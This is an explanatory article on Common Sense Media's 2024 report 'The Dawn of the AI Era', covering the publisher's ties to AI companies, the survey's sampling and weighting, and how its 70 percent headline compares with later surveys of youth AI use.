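# Common Sense Media's "The Dawn of the AI Era": how teens and parents use generative AI at home and at school

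## The report, its publisher and its place among later surveys

*The Dawn of the AI Era* (2024), by Mary Madden, Angela Calvin, Alexa Hasse and Amanda Lenhart, is a survey report on how American teenagers and their parents use generative AI and what they think of it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or other content on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit organisation that works on children and technology, published the report on 18 September 2024.

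Ipsos, a polling company, conducted the survey online between 15 March and 20 April 2024, about five months before the report was published. It surveyed both members of 1,045 pairs, each made up of a parent or guardian and one of their teens aged 13 to 18. A summary near the front of the report lists the survey period as March to May, but the methodology and chart notes both use the narrower dates. ChatGPT had then been open to the public for about sixteen months.

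Five funders supported the report: Carnegie Corporation of New York, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Siegel Family Endowment, and Jennifer Caldwell and John H.N. Fisher, who gave jointly. Madden and her co-authors wrote for people who plan school programmes, research and policy. They open with eleven key findings, then cover the same topics in four parts. Part one covers which tools teens and parents use and what teens use them for. Part two covers school, including assignments, teachers and rules. Part three reports how teens and parents judge the benefits and risks of generative AI in education, including its effect on inequality. Part four covers the skills, studies and jobs that teens expect to pursue.

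Common Sense Media put four results in its press release of the same day, *New Report Shows Students Are Embracing Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- 70 percent of teens had used at least one kind of generative AI tool.
- Among the parents of those teens, 37 percent thought their child had used one.
- 40 percent of teens had used generative AI to help with school assignments.
- 83 percent of parents said their child's school had not communicated with them about it.

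### The tools in question

A generative tool composes something new, whereas an ordinary search engine finds existing pages. Its makers train a program on a very large amount of text or pictures until it can predict which words are likely to follow others, or what a picture matching a description would look like. The program uses those predictions to build its answer. The result is usually fluent, but the process doesn't guarantee that it is true, so teachers and parents worry about accuracy as well as cheating.

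Madden and colleagues sorted the tools of early 2024 into four kinds.

| Kind of tool | What the user gets | Examples in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or text generator | Written replies in a conversation, or a draft of an essay, email or summary | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Snap's My AI |
| Image generator | A still picture made from a written description | DALL-E, Bing Image Creator, Photoshop's AI features |
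| Video generator | A moving picture made from a description or an image | Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Google VideoPoet |
| AI-supported search | An AI-written answer among or above the usual links | Bing, Google SGE, Brave Summarizer |

My AI is a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. Google SGE, short for Search Generative Experience, was an experimental form of Google's search. The video examples include Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which most people in early 2024 knew as tools for making still images, so a teen who had used one of them could reasonably have been unsure which box to tick.

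Between the report's fieldwork and its publication, Google began showing AI-written overviews in its main search results by default, and Meta made it possible to query its own AI from the search boxes of Facebook and Instagram. The report says users "are seeing their chances to opt in evaporate". A survey question about whether somebody has "used" generative AI therefore meant something slightly different in spring 2024, when using it was more often a choice, than it does now.

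### Common Sense Media's four jobs

Parents mostly know Common Sense Media for its ratings and reviews, but its website gives equal rank to the headings "We Rate," "We Educate," "We Advocate" and "Our Research." It works on AI in all four areas, publishing risk ratings of chatbots and other products, writing lessons and teacher training, campaigning for laws, and running surveys like this one.

The four jobs support one another. On its web page for *The Dawn of the AI Era* (2024), Common Sense Media says that most parents are unaware of their teens' AI use and that schools are struggling to keep pace. The same page offers a parents' guide to AI, product reviews, a white paper on AI in schools, AI literacy lessons for grades 6 to 12 and a training course for teachers. This is not improper, and a nonprofit that found a need and ignored it would look worse, but it does mean that the same organisation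 measured the need and supplies resources that might meet it.

### Partnerships and money from AI companies

Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 29 January, about six weeks before fieldwork for the survey began. The two organisations agreed to produce AI guidelines and educational materials for parents, teachers and young people. They also agreed to use Common Sense Media's ratings to choose family-friendly GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) for OpenAI's online store. The announcement includes no mention of payment in either direction. The partnership's first product, a free one-hour course for schoolteachers called "ChatGPT Foundations for K-12 Educators", came out two months after the survey report.

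Funding from AI companies is documented from 2026. On 5 May 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products for risks to children and publishes the results, on the model of car crash tests. Its industry-related funders are Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, the OpenAI Foundation, and Pinterest. Private donors and the Walton Family Foundation also contribute. CNN put the starting budget at $20 million a year. On its website, in *We're crash-testing AI*, the Institute acknowledges, "Some of our funders make AI products that we test." It says that it alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and that it keeps complete editorial independence over what it publishes. A conflict-of-interest rule bars current employees and affiliates of funders from its board of advisers. The rule does not bar former executives of other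 AI developers, and John Giannandrea, who ran AI at Apple and earlier at Google, is on the board.

A handful of ratings cannot show whether the promise has been kept, because the products really do differ. Tech Policy Press, in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, listed the funders next to the ratings of "high risk" for ChatGPT-5 and "moderate risk" for Claude. The Youth AI Safety Institute gives its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and to the AI features of Google Search. Neither xAI nor Google is among the funders it names, which could suggest bias, although ChatGPT's rating could suggest the opposite. The rating of Claude dates from March 2026, before the launch.

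### Campaigns for laws on children and AI

Common Sense Media's relationship with OpenAI looks less close in light of California's Assembly Bill 1064. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, while OpenAI's lobbyists were among its active opponents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The bill would have required AI companions (chatbots designed or used for conversation and company) to meet basic safety requirements before companies could offer them to minors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Common Sense Media's response, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), blamed lobbying by large technology companies.

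After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a rival initiative that mirrored a law Newsom had already signed (CalMatters, 2026). The two sides then merged their proposals, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced the joint measure on 9 January. It would have required companies to check users' ages, stop advertising aimed at children, give parents controls and submit to independent safety audits. The state attorney general would have enforced it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told KQED that the alliance appealed to the company because of Common Sense Media's credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, which is relevant when weighing the ties between the two organisations.

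Other campaigners disliked the bargain, and in March 2026 a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. LAist reported another objection, that changing the measure after voters approved it would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, a high bar for rules about a fast-changing technology.

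California enacted its law through the legislature. In its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Common Sense Media backed a chatbot bill by Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla. On 31 August, OpenAI endorsed Senate Bill 1119, from the same three legislators, in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, a post by its policy chief, O'Leary (2026). Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. It sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, as Lecher (2026) explained in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

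The organisation uses surveys to support these campaigns. The January announcement included the finding that nearly three in four teens had used AI companions, and the March statement cited the organisation's own research as grounds for the bill.

### What the ties mean for the 2024 survey

None of the survey's five funders is an AI company. The Institute did not exist in 2024, so its funders cannot have paid for the survey through it. The closest link is Fisher, of the venture-capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, who later also donated to the Institute. Common Sense Media's partnership with OpenAI overlapped with the fieldwork, but the report's credits list no AI company among the contributors.

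Ipsos's involvement is a real but limited safeguard. The company recruited the respondents and collected their answers, so Common Sense Media did not gather the data that would support its own case. But Lenhart, then Common Sense Media's head of research, developed the questionnaire with Madden, and the four authors analysed and interpreted the results. Ipsos's involvement is therefore not independent support for the choice of questions, or for the choice of which percentages, out of several hundred, to use as headlines. Any influence from the publisher's interests would most likely appear in those choices.

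Common Sense Media has competing interests in the results. As a campaigner for stricter laws, it gains from alarming numbers. As a partner of OpenAI, it gains from hopeful ones, and as a publisher of lessons, it gains from any sign that families and schools lack guidance. These interests don't make a figure wrong, but they are a reason to read the survey question before the headline. Madden and colleagues make that fairly easy by printing the question's wording and the base, the group of respondents used to calculate the percentage, under most charts.

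In a press release issued jointly with OpenAI to promote a course on ChatGPT for teachers, Common Sense Media (2024) quoted its senior director of AI programmes, Robbie Torney, as saying that its research showed "seven in 10 students are already using tools like ChatGPT for their schoolwork". The survey data were sound enough on this point, but the release misreported them. In the 2024 survey, 70 percent of teens had used some form of generative AI, including search engines, for any purpose, and 40 percent had used it for school assignments.

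### The surveys that followed

Common Sense Media has since run several more surveys, and their similar titles invite confusion. In order, the main ones are:

- a 2025 survey of teens about AI companions, the source of the "three in four" figure;
- the spring 2026 AI census, in full "The Common Sense Media Census: AI Use by Tweens and Teens, 2026", which put questions about AI to 1,204 people aged 9 to 17;
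- the August 2026 schoolwork survey, "Teens in the AI Era: Schoolwork and Skills That Matter", which covered more than 1,000 teens;
- the October 2026 media census, "The 2026 Common Sense Media Census: Tech and Media Use by Tweens and Teens", which covered 1,211 people aged 9 to 17.

The August survey's headline finding, that 70 percent of teens use AI for schoolwork, is easy to confuse with the earlier headline number. Torney's sentence, which was wrong in 2024, would therefore be correct in 2026.

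The October 2026 media census is the survey most likely to be confused with *The Dawn of the AI Era*, because it is the newest and has had national press coverage, but it is not a new edition of that report. Common Sense Media (2026) published it on 27 October as the successor to a media census of five years earlier. It covers everything young people do on screens in their free time, from television and short videos to games and social media, and includes AI for the first time, as one activity among many. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, Chatterjee's (2026) report for NPR, took its figure from this census, which found that 65 percent of those aged 9 to 17 had used AI in their free time. This does not show a decline from the 70 percent of 2024, because the newer figure includes children as young as nine and leaves out schoolwork. Among teens alone, the share was 77 percent,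 according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

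## Checking who was asked and how precise the figures are

Common Sense Media calls the 2024 survey "nationally representative", so its 1,045 teenagers are used to represent millions. How well they do so depends partly on how Ipsos found them and partly on the corrections it made after collecting their answers.

### How Ipsos found the pairs

Ipsos started with parents, most of whom belonged to KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take online surveys. People can join only by invitation. According to Ipsos' methods guide, *KnowledgePanel*, the company mails invitations to addresses drawn at random from the US Postal Service's list, and gives households without internet access a device and a free connection. Each household has a known chance of selection, which makes the panel a probability sample and allows researchers to calculate a margin of error. Ipsos can survey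 teenage panel members directly, but it usually goes through their parents because it finds that this reaches a more representative set of teens.

Another 117 respondents came from Ipsos's opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up. Madden and colleagues explain that Ipsos used these panels to reach more people from smaller racial and ethnic groups. For the same reason, Ipsos oversampled, recruiting extra respondents from these groups until it had about 250 pairs with a Black teen and 300 with a Latino teen. A proportional sample would have included too few Black teens in particular to analyse separately.

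Each parent gave permission, then the teen agreed to take part, and both answered online in English or Spanish for a small payment. The report gives two field periods. The right one is probably 15 March to 20 April 2024, because *Gen AI use for parents and teens* (Ipsos, 2024) gives the same dates. The dates matter a little because people answering in late May could have been describing a Google search that already showed AI overviews.

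Madden and colleagues report no response rate, but a later survey on the same panel gives an idea of what it might have been. For Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of parent-teen pairs from autumn 2025, Ipsos invited 3,516 panel members who had earlier said they had a teenager. Of these, 2,331 responded, 2,067 were eligible, and 1,458 completed the survey with their teen. Most households that Ipsos approaches never join the panel, and some members later leave. With those losses counted, the response rate was 1.2 percent.

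A rate that low means the people who answer are unusual at least in their willingness to answer, though it doesn't make their answers wrong. Ipsos can correct for that difference only through traits it has measured.

### How weighting corrects the sample

Black teens made up about 24 percent of the respondents, far more than their share of American teenagers, so unweighted totals would have reflected their answers too heavily. Ipsos corrected for this by weighting the responses, counting some teens as less than one person and others as more until the sample matched the population.

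The survey's weighting began with design weights, which account for each respondent's chance of being selected. These were then adjusted by raking, a method that matches the sample to the population on one trait at a time and repeats until all the traits match. Raking needs only the population total for each trait, as Pew Research Center notes, so the statistician doesn't have to know how the traits combine in individual people.

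A hypothetical sample of 1,000 teens has 250 Black teens when it should have 140, and 500 teens with a college-educated parent when it should have 400. Of the 250 Black teens, 100 have a college-educated parent.

| Step | Black teens (target 140) | Teens with a college-educated parent (target 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Before raking | 250 | 500 |
| Correct for race | 140 | 515 |
| Correct for parents' education | 147 | 400 |
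| Correct for race again | 140 | 401 |

Each correction undoes a little of the one before it, but the errors shrink quickly, and after three steps both totals are within one teen of their targets. Real surveys use the same method with more traits.

Ipsos took its weighting targets from the March 2022 supplement to the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, so they were two years old when the teens answered. Madden and colleagues don't list the traits Ipsos weighted on. For a similar Ipsos survey of parent-teen pairs in spring 2022, Pew Research Center (2022) listed age by gender, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, parents' education, household income, household size and language, and the 2024 list was probably not very different. Finally, Ipsos trimmed the most extreme weights so no single teen could count for too much.

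Weighting lowered the report's best-known figure. Of the 1,045 teens, 763 (73 percent) had used at least one kind of generative AI, but the published figure is 70 percent because the raw sample contained too many users. Weighting also lowered the figure for schoolwork, from 43 percent (452 teens) to 40 percent. One possible reason for the excess of users is that the sample over-represented families with a college-educated parent, whose teens were more likely to be users (74 percent against 66). Madden and colleagues don't publish enough detail to confirm this.

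The bases printed under the charts are unweighted counts of respondents, while the percentages are weighted, so multiplying a percentage by the sample size may not give a printed base. For example, 70% of 1,045 is about 732, but no chart has that base.

### What the margin of error allows for

A different random sample of teens would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of error puts a range around a figure to allow for this. At 95 percent confidence, if Ipsos drew many samples in the same way, about 95 percent of the resulting ranges would contain the true population figure.

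For a simple random sample, in which everybody has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, so pollsters usually quote the margin for that value. With 1,045 teens, it is ±3.0 percentage points.

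Madden and colleagues state a margin of ±3.6 points for teens, compared with ±3.03 for a simple random sample of 1,045. The difference comes from weighting. When some teens count for much more than others, the results depend more heavily on fewer people, so chance affects them more. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins. Here (3.6 ÷ 3.03)² is about 1.41. Dividing 1,045 by 1.41 gives roughly 740, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 740 teens, nearly 30 percent fewer than took part. A loss of this size is normal. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) implies almost the same design effect for teens in its spring 2022 survey, which had a margin of ±3.2 points from 1,316 pairs.

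The parents' margin of ±3.1 points is harder to explain. It is barely wider than the margin for a simple random sample, which suggests that weighting reduced the effective sample size by only about 4 percent. Yet the parents came from the same households as the teens, with the same oversamples to scale down. We would expect some gap between the two margins if Ipsos weighted parents and teens separately, as it did for Pew, where it started with the parent weights and adjusted them further for teens. But Pew's margins were ±3.2 and ±3.1 in 2022 and identical in 2025, while the gap in the 2024 survey is half a point. Neither Ipsos nor Madden and colleagues explain this gap, so a cautious reader can use ±3.6 for both groups.

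The report gives no margins for smaller groups, but the design effect makes it possible to estimate them.

| Group of teens | Number | Simple random margin | Margin with a design effect of 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teens | 1,045 | ±3.0 | ±3.6 |
| Users of generative AI | 763 | ±3.5 | ±4.2 |
| Users for schoolwork | 452 | ±4.6 | ±5.5 |
| Latino teens | 300 | ±5.7 | ±6.7 |
| Black teens | 250 | ±6.2 | ±7.4 |

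The margins in the last column may be slightly too wide for Black and Latino teens, because part of the weighting only restores the balance between groups, without changing the balance within them. For questions put to all Black teens in the survey, about ±7 points is a reasonable estimate. Many questions went only to AI users, or only to teens whose teachers had taken a position on AI. The finding on wrongly flagged work comes from one of these questions, so its margin needs a separate calculation.

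Percentages far from 50 have narrower margins of error. For the 70 percent of all teens who had used generative AI, the margin is about ±3.3 points, or roughly 67 to 73 percent. A comparison between two groups has a wider margin than either group alone, since chance can push one figure up and the other down. If Black and Latino teens are both near 50 percent on a question, a gap of less than about 10 points between them could easily be due to chance.

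### What the margin leaves out

These calculations cover only random sampling error. They strictly apply only to the probability sample, because nobody knows an opt-in respondent's chance of being selected. Ipsos says opt-in panels also contain too many heavy internet users, which is a problem in a survey about AI. People who rush through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully are a worse problem. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, these people disproportionately claimed to be young or Hispanic, and the errors for those groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the general population.

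The opt-in respondents probably distort the 2024 totals only slightly. The 117 of them make up 11 percent of the sample, so even if their rate of reported AI use were 20 percentage points higher than the other respondents', they would raise the overall figure by only about 2 points, before any correction. But if all of them were in the Black and Latino oversamples, as the report's explanation suggests but does not confirm, they would make up about a fifth of those two groups, and the same difference would raise the groups' combined figure by about 4 points. Ipsos ran quality checks and weighted the two sources together, which should reduce the distortion. Publishing the opt-in respondents' answers separately would have shown how much remained.

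The panel is good but not perfect. In defence of its methods, Ipsos (2026) cites a comparison by Link and colleagues (2023), who found that KnowledgePanel results differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 percentage points on average. Part of that difference is due to chance in sampling, so it would be wrong to add it to the stated margin of error. Still, it is a reason to give little weight to a difference of two or three points between this survey and another.

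Recruiting teens through their parents affects who ends up in the sample, and weighting may not correct for this. Teens could not take part if their parents ignored the invitation or refused permission. *Using online technologies to improve diversity and inclusion in cognitive interviews*, a paper on interviewing young people, cites a meta-analysis which found that requiring parental consent systematically biased samples of minors. Families in which parent and teen get along well enough to complete a survey together may also talk about AI more than other families do, but the report has no figures that could test this.

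Some teens may have answered with a parent nearby. Ipsos's sample consent form for surveys of pairs, in its *Documentation for Human Subject Review Committees* (2018), has the parent answer first and then ask the teen to complete the other part, but it doesn't ask the parent to leave the teen alone. It is unknown whether Ipsos used the same wording in 2024. Research on other sensitive behaviour suggests that a parent's presence can affect teens' answers. *An exploration of the data collection methods utilised with children* describes work by Kann and colleagues, who found that teens reported more risky behaviour in a school survey than in a household one and attributed the difference to privacy from parents. The 2024 questionnaire reminded teens that the survey was "entirely confidential" before asking about their teacher's permission. That reassures them about the researchers but doesn't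 prevent a parent from seeing their answers.

Students may hide their AI use even when they answer a survey alone. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* describes a study in which Yier Ling, Alex Imas and Alex Kale asked university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 percent said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. The researchers suspect that students underreport their own use out of shame, but KQED pointed out that students could equally be overestimating their peers' use.

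Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, avoided this ambiguity with a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group's list includes an additional, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people to whom it applies. Among Vietnamese undergraduates, the rate of AI cheating measured this way was almost three times the rate found by asking directly. Vietnamese undergraduates differ greatly from American 13-year-olds, so the same multiple can't be applied to the 2024 survey, but teens in that survey probably underreported too, at least about using AI on schoolwork without permission.

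Teens can also overreport. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a review of surveys about drugs and alcohol, mentions a study in which 4 percent of high school students reported taking "bindro", a drug that does not exist. A few joke or careless answers hardly affect a figure of 70 percent, but they could make up a noticeable part of a figure near 10 percent.

Some teens may have answered honestly but misunderstood the question. *What Teens Really Hear* (Marshall, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) drew on 50 interviews that tested survey questions on people aged 11 to 18. The term "generative Artificial Intelligence" confused teens, who don't call it that, so the researchers changed the wording to "AI" and "ChatGPT". The 2024 survey asked whether teens had ever used "generative AI" to help with school assignments. Its methodology describes no such interviews, whereas SSRS's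 *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that young people tested the questions for the spring 2026 AI census beforehand.

The survey excludes some teenagers and gives no separate results for others. It included 18-year-olds only if they were still in high school, so its figures for "teens 13 to 18" shouldn't be applied to 18-year-olds who have left high school, including college freshmen. The totals include Asian, Pacific Islander and Native American teens, as well as the 15 users of generative AI who gave a gender other than boy or girl, but there were too few in each group for separate results. The report also gives no separate figures on how the 64 LGBTQ+ users use the tools. For all these groups, the survey offers only the national average, which may be a poor guide.

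## Counting users: what the 70 percent figure includes

The headline figure of 70 percent combines teens' answers about four kinds of generative AI tool. Ipsos asked teens, "How often, if ever, have you used the following kinds of generative AI systems?", and listed the four kinds with product names as examples. Madden and colleagues counted a teen as a user if they had used any of the four even once, for any purpose. The figure therefore includes teens who opened ChatGPT every evening as well as teens who made a single picture and lost interest.

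| Kind of tool | Teens who had ever used it | Daily | Several times a week | A few times a month or less | Parents who had ever used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported search | 56% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 55% |
| Chatbots and text generators | 51% | 11% | 13% | 27% | 38% |
| Image generators | 34% | 6% | 7% | 21% | 26% |
| Video generators | 22% | 6% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

(For daily use of video generators, the report's text has 6 percent and its chart has 7, presumably because of rounding.)

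The teens' four shares add up to 163 percent, so the average teen had tried 1.63 of the four kinds. Among teens who had tried at least one, the average was about 2.3. Parents had tried 1.34 on average. They were well behind their children on chatbots and somewhat behind on images and video, but level on search.

### "Ever used" and "uses"

A teen who used a tool only once counts as a user, and the answer options make it hard to tell how many teens used one much more often. The lowest option above "never" was "a few times per month or less", which groups a teen who tried a chatbot once in 2023 with one who used it every other week. More than half of the chatbot users chose that option, as did about six in ten users of image generators.

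The number of teens who used AI in spring 2024 therefore depends on what counts as use. In the survey, seven in ten had tried some form of AI, and half had tried a chatbot. About a quarter used a chatbot several times a week or more, and one in nine used one daily. Reporting that "70 percent of teens use AI" suggests that they use it close to daily, but the figure includes all teens who had tried it.

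The published shares don't show how many teens used at least one kind of tool every day. The figure is at least 20 percent, the share who used AI-supported search daily. It can't be much above 43 percent, the sum of the four daily shares, which would be the total if no teen used two kinds daily. It is probably in the lower half of that range, since heavy users of one tool tend to be heavy users of others, but this is a guess.

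### How much of the total comes from search

The largest group in the 70 percent is teens who used generative AI through search engines, which many people who associate the term with ChatGPT may not realise. Since 51 percent of teens had used a chatbot, the total without search would be at least 51 percent, so at most 19 percent of teens could have counted as users because of search alone. The real number is likely to be smaller, because some teens who had never used a chatbot had used an image or video generator.

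The search figure may be too high. In spring 2024, most people who wanted AI-written answers from Google had to sign up for its experimental version. Bing showed AI-written answers, but it had also been an ordinary search engine for 15 years, and the survey named it as an example. A teen who had used Bing on a school laptop and had only paid attention to the links could easily have said yes.

The parents' answers fit this suspicion. Search is the only one of the four kinds that parents had used about as much as teens. AI may have reached people of every age through search engines they already used, or some respondents of every age may have been reporting ordinary search engine use. Either would produce nearly equal shares, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

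Google's AI Overviews, which reached users in the United States in May 2024, a few weeks after fieldwork ended, made it harder to define who has used generative AI. One teen might read only the overview, another might scroll past it to the links, and a third might read it without knowing that AI wrote it. It isn't obvious which of them should count as users, and the teens themselves would probably disagree.

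Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the report on the spring 2026 AI census, dealt with this by widening the question. It showed children a definition of AI that named the summaries in Google's results, then asked how often they "use or interact with" any type of AI. In reply to a further question, 75 percent of those aged 9 to 17 said they had used or interacted with such summaries. That is still surprisingly low, given how many Google searches show a summary at the top. Some of the remaining quarter must have seen one and either not noticed it or not thought it counted, so even the improved question partly measures what children notice.

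### The examples of video generators

The 2024 survey named Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and VideoPoet as video generators, but they were poor examples. Midjourney didn't release its first video model until June 2025. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, had released a video model in November 2023, but called it Stable Video Diffusion. Google had shown VideoPoet as a research project but hadn't opened it to the public, so almost no teens could have used it.

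It is therefore unclear what the 22 percent of teens who reported using a video generator had actually used. Some had surely made AI video with other products, while others had probably made only still pictures. Common Sense Media avoided this problem in its 2026 census by combining image and video generators into one category, with Midjourney among the examples.

This confusion has little effect on the 70 percent figure. A teen who made pictures with Midjourney but reported it as video still used generative AI, and is counted once either way. The total is too high only if it includes teens who had never used generative AI, which is a bigger concern with search. The separate shares for images and video are much less reliable, and the 22 percent figure is best not quoted.

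### The gap by parents' education

Madden and colleagues report that the gap between teens with a college-educated parent (74 percent) and other teens (66 percent) is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large. If the two groups were about equal in size, and the weighting affected them as it affected the whole sample, the margin of error on the gap would be between 6 and 7 points, so the real gap could be as small as 1 or 2 points or as large as 15.

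Most of the difference seems to come from chatbots, which 57 percent of teens with a college-educated parent had used, compared with 45 percent of other teens. Madden and colleagues found no notable differences between groups of teens in their use of AI-supported search. So a total that includes search makes the gap look narrower than it was for chatbots, the tool most people mean by AI. The spring 2026 AI census breaks its results down by household income instead of parents' education, and finds similar rates of overall use at every income level. But that total also includes search summaries, so it could hide a similar gap in chatbot use.

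### Five surveys and five questions

Other surveys give a range of totals for young people's use of AI. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted one a few months earlier, in late 2023, for Common Sense Media and Hopelab, which works on young people's mental health. Pew Research Center's figures from autumn 2025 cover only chatbots. HispanicAd's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), which reproduces Pew's summary, puts use at 64 percent and daily use at about three in ten. MediaPost's *AI Chatbots Join Social Media In Teens' Digital Lives* gives the daily share as more than a quarter, so the exact figure is probably just under 30 percent.

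| Survey | When people answered | Ages | Sample | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | 4 October to 14 November 2023 | 14 to 22 | 1,274 | "Generative artificial intelligence (AI) tools, such as ChatGPT" | 51% had used them |
| 2024 survey | 15 March to 20 April 2024 | 13 to 18 | 1,045 parent-teen pairs | Four kinds of tool, including AI-supported search | 70% had used at least one |
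| Pew Research Center | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 13 to 17 | 1,458 parent-teen pairs | AI chatbots | 64% use them, about 3 in 10 daily |
| Spring 2026 AI census | 18 to 26 March 2026 | 9 to 17 | 1,204 | "Use or interact with any type of AI" | 86% do; 24% daily (29% of teens) |
| October 2026 media census | 29 April to 11 May 2026 | 9 to 17 | 1,211 | AI tools such as chatbots and companions, in free time | 65% had used them (77% of teens); 47% of teens weekly |

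The increase from 51 to 70 percent in five months, shown in the first two rows, could have come entirely from asking about more kinds of tool. The NORC question gave ChatGPT as its only example, and the share of teens in the 2024 survey who had used a chatbot was also 51 percent. The ages differ as well, since NORC's respondents included adults up to 22. Madden and colleagues mention the NORC figure and the difference in wording in a footnote, and don't present the two figures as a trend.

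The two censuses of 2026 show most clearly how wording can change a survey's results. Common Sense Media (2026) released the AI census on 8 June and the media census in late October, but fieldwork for the second began only about five weeks after fieldwork for the first ended, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026). Both surveys covered the same ages, yet one total is 86 percent and the other 65. The difference comes from what each survey counted rather than from a fall in use. The AI census counted search summaries, writing assistants such as Grammarly and anything that children used at school. The media census was about free time, and Common Sense Media describes the AI in it as "generative AI tools such as chatbots and companions".

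When the questions are closer, so are the answers. In the AI census, 67 percent of children had used a chatbot, which is within 2 points of the media census total. (A note under the AI census chart gives the 1,032 users of AI as the base for that question, but the 67 percent is a share of all 1,204 children. The census counts 823 chatbot users, and 823 is 68 percent of 1,204 before weighting.)

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that a higher share of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a companion than had used any chatbot in Pew's survey a few months later. Companions are a type of chatbot, so the two organisations can't have measured the same thing. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the companion survey, has shown its definition, which describes companions by what a person can do with them, such as "chat about your day, interests, or anything on your mind",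 and excludes tools like homework helpers that just answer questions. A teen who had once chatted with ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have said yes. "Have used" also includes teens who tried a companion and stopped, some of whom might tell Pew that they don't use chatbots.

### Why 70 cannot be subtracted from 77

The 7-point difference between the 70 percent of teens in 2024 and the 77 percent in the October 2026 media census is not a reliable measure of growth, because the two figures count different uses. The 70 percent includes search engines, image generators, video generators and anything done for school. The 77 percent leaves out schoolwork, and Common Sense Media's description of it does not list search summaries among the tools. The age ranges also differ slightly.

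Most of these differences make the 2024 definition broader, so the subtraction probably overstates the growth. The closest 2024 match to the media census question is the chatbot share of 51 percent, which would make the difference 26 points. That isn't a precise measure of growth either, but it shows how much the result depends on which 2024 figure is used.

Subtracting 70 from the 86 percent in the AI census is no better, because that survey defines use more broadly and includes children as young as nine. Common Sense Media warns that the two figures "are not strictly comparable", but places them side by side to argue that AI has spread at least as fast as social media did.

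### The trend that remains

Chatbots allow the best comparison because three of the surveys asked about them separately. In spring 2024, 51 percent of teens had used one. In autumn 2025, 64 percent told Pew that they used them. In spring 2026, 71 percent of teens aged 13 to 15 and 77 percent of those aged 16 and 17 had ever used one, or about 73 percent overall. The rise from 2024 to 2026 is about 22 points, with a sampling error of about 6 points in either direction. The surveys used different panels and listed different products, which makes the exact size of the rise uncertain, but those differences probably don't explain a rise this large.

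Daily use of chatbots grew even faster, from 11 percent of teens in 2024 to just under 30 percent in Pew's survey eighteen months later. This is probably the most important change since *The Dawn of the AI Era*, and the 70 percent figure doesn't measure it. The typical teen user in 2024 used a chatbot now and then, but by late 2025 more than four in ten teen users used one every day.

The surveys show no trend in daily use of all kinds of AI. The AI census found that 29 percent of teens used some type of AI daily in spring 2026, and the 2024 figure could have been anywhere between 20 and 43 percent. Oddly, the 2026 figure is no higher than Pew's for chatbots alone, even though it includes search. Perhaps daily use levelled off over the winter, or perhaps teens who are asked about "any type of AI" don't think of every search overview they have scrolled past.

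The share of teens who reported using AI-supported search rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 80 percent in 2026. Search products changed more than teens' search habits did over that period, so a teen who searched the same way in both years could have answered no in 2024 and yes in 2026.

About nine in ten American teens now use or interact with some form of AI, about three in four have used a chatbot, and somewhat under a third use AI daily. Anyone quoting the nine-in-ten figure should mention that it includes search summaries.

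### Children under 13

The 2024 survey covered no one under 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. Both 2026 censuses started at age 9. In the media census, 36 percent of 9-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, and the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that this rose to 55 percent at age 11 and 73 percent at age 13. Among children aged 9 to 12, 49 percent had used one, and 26 percent used AI at least weekly in their free time.

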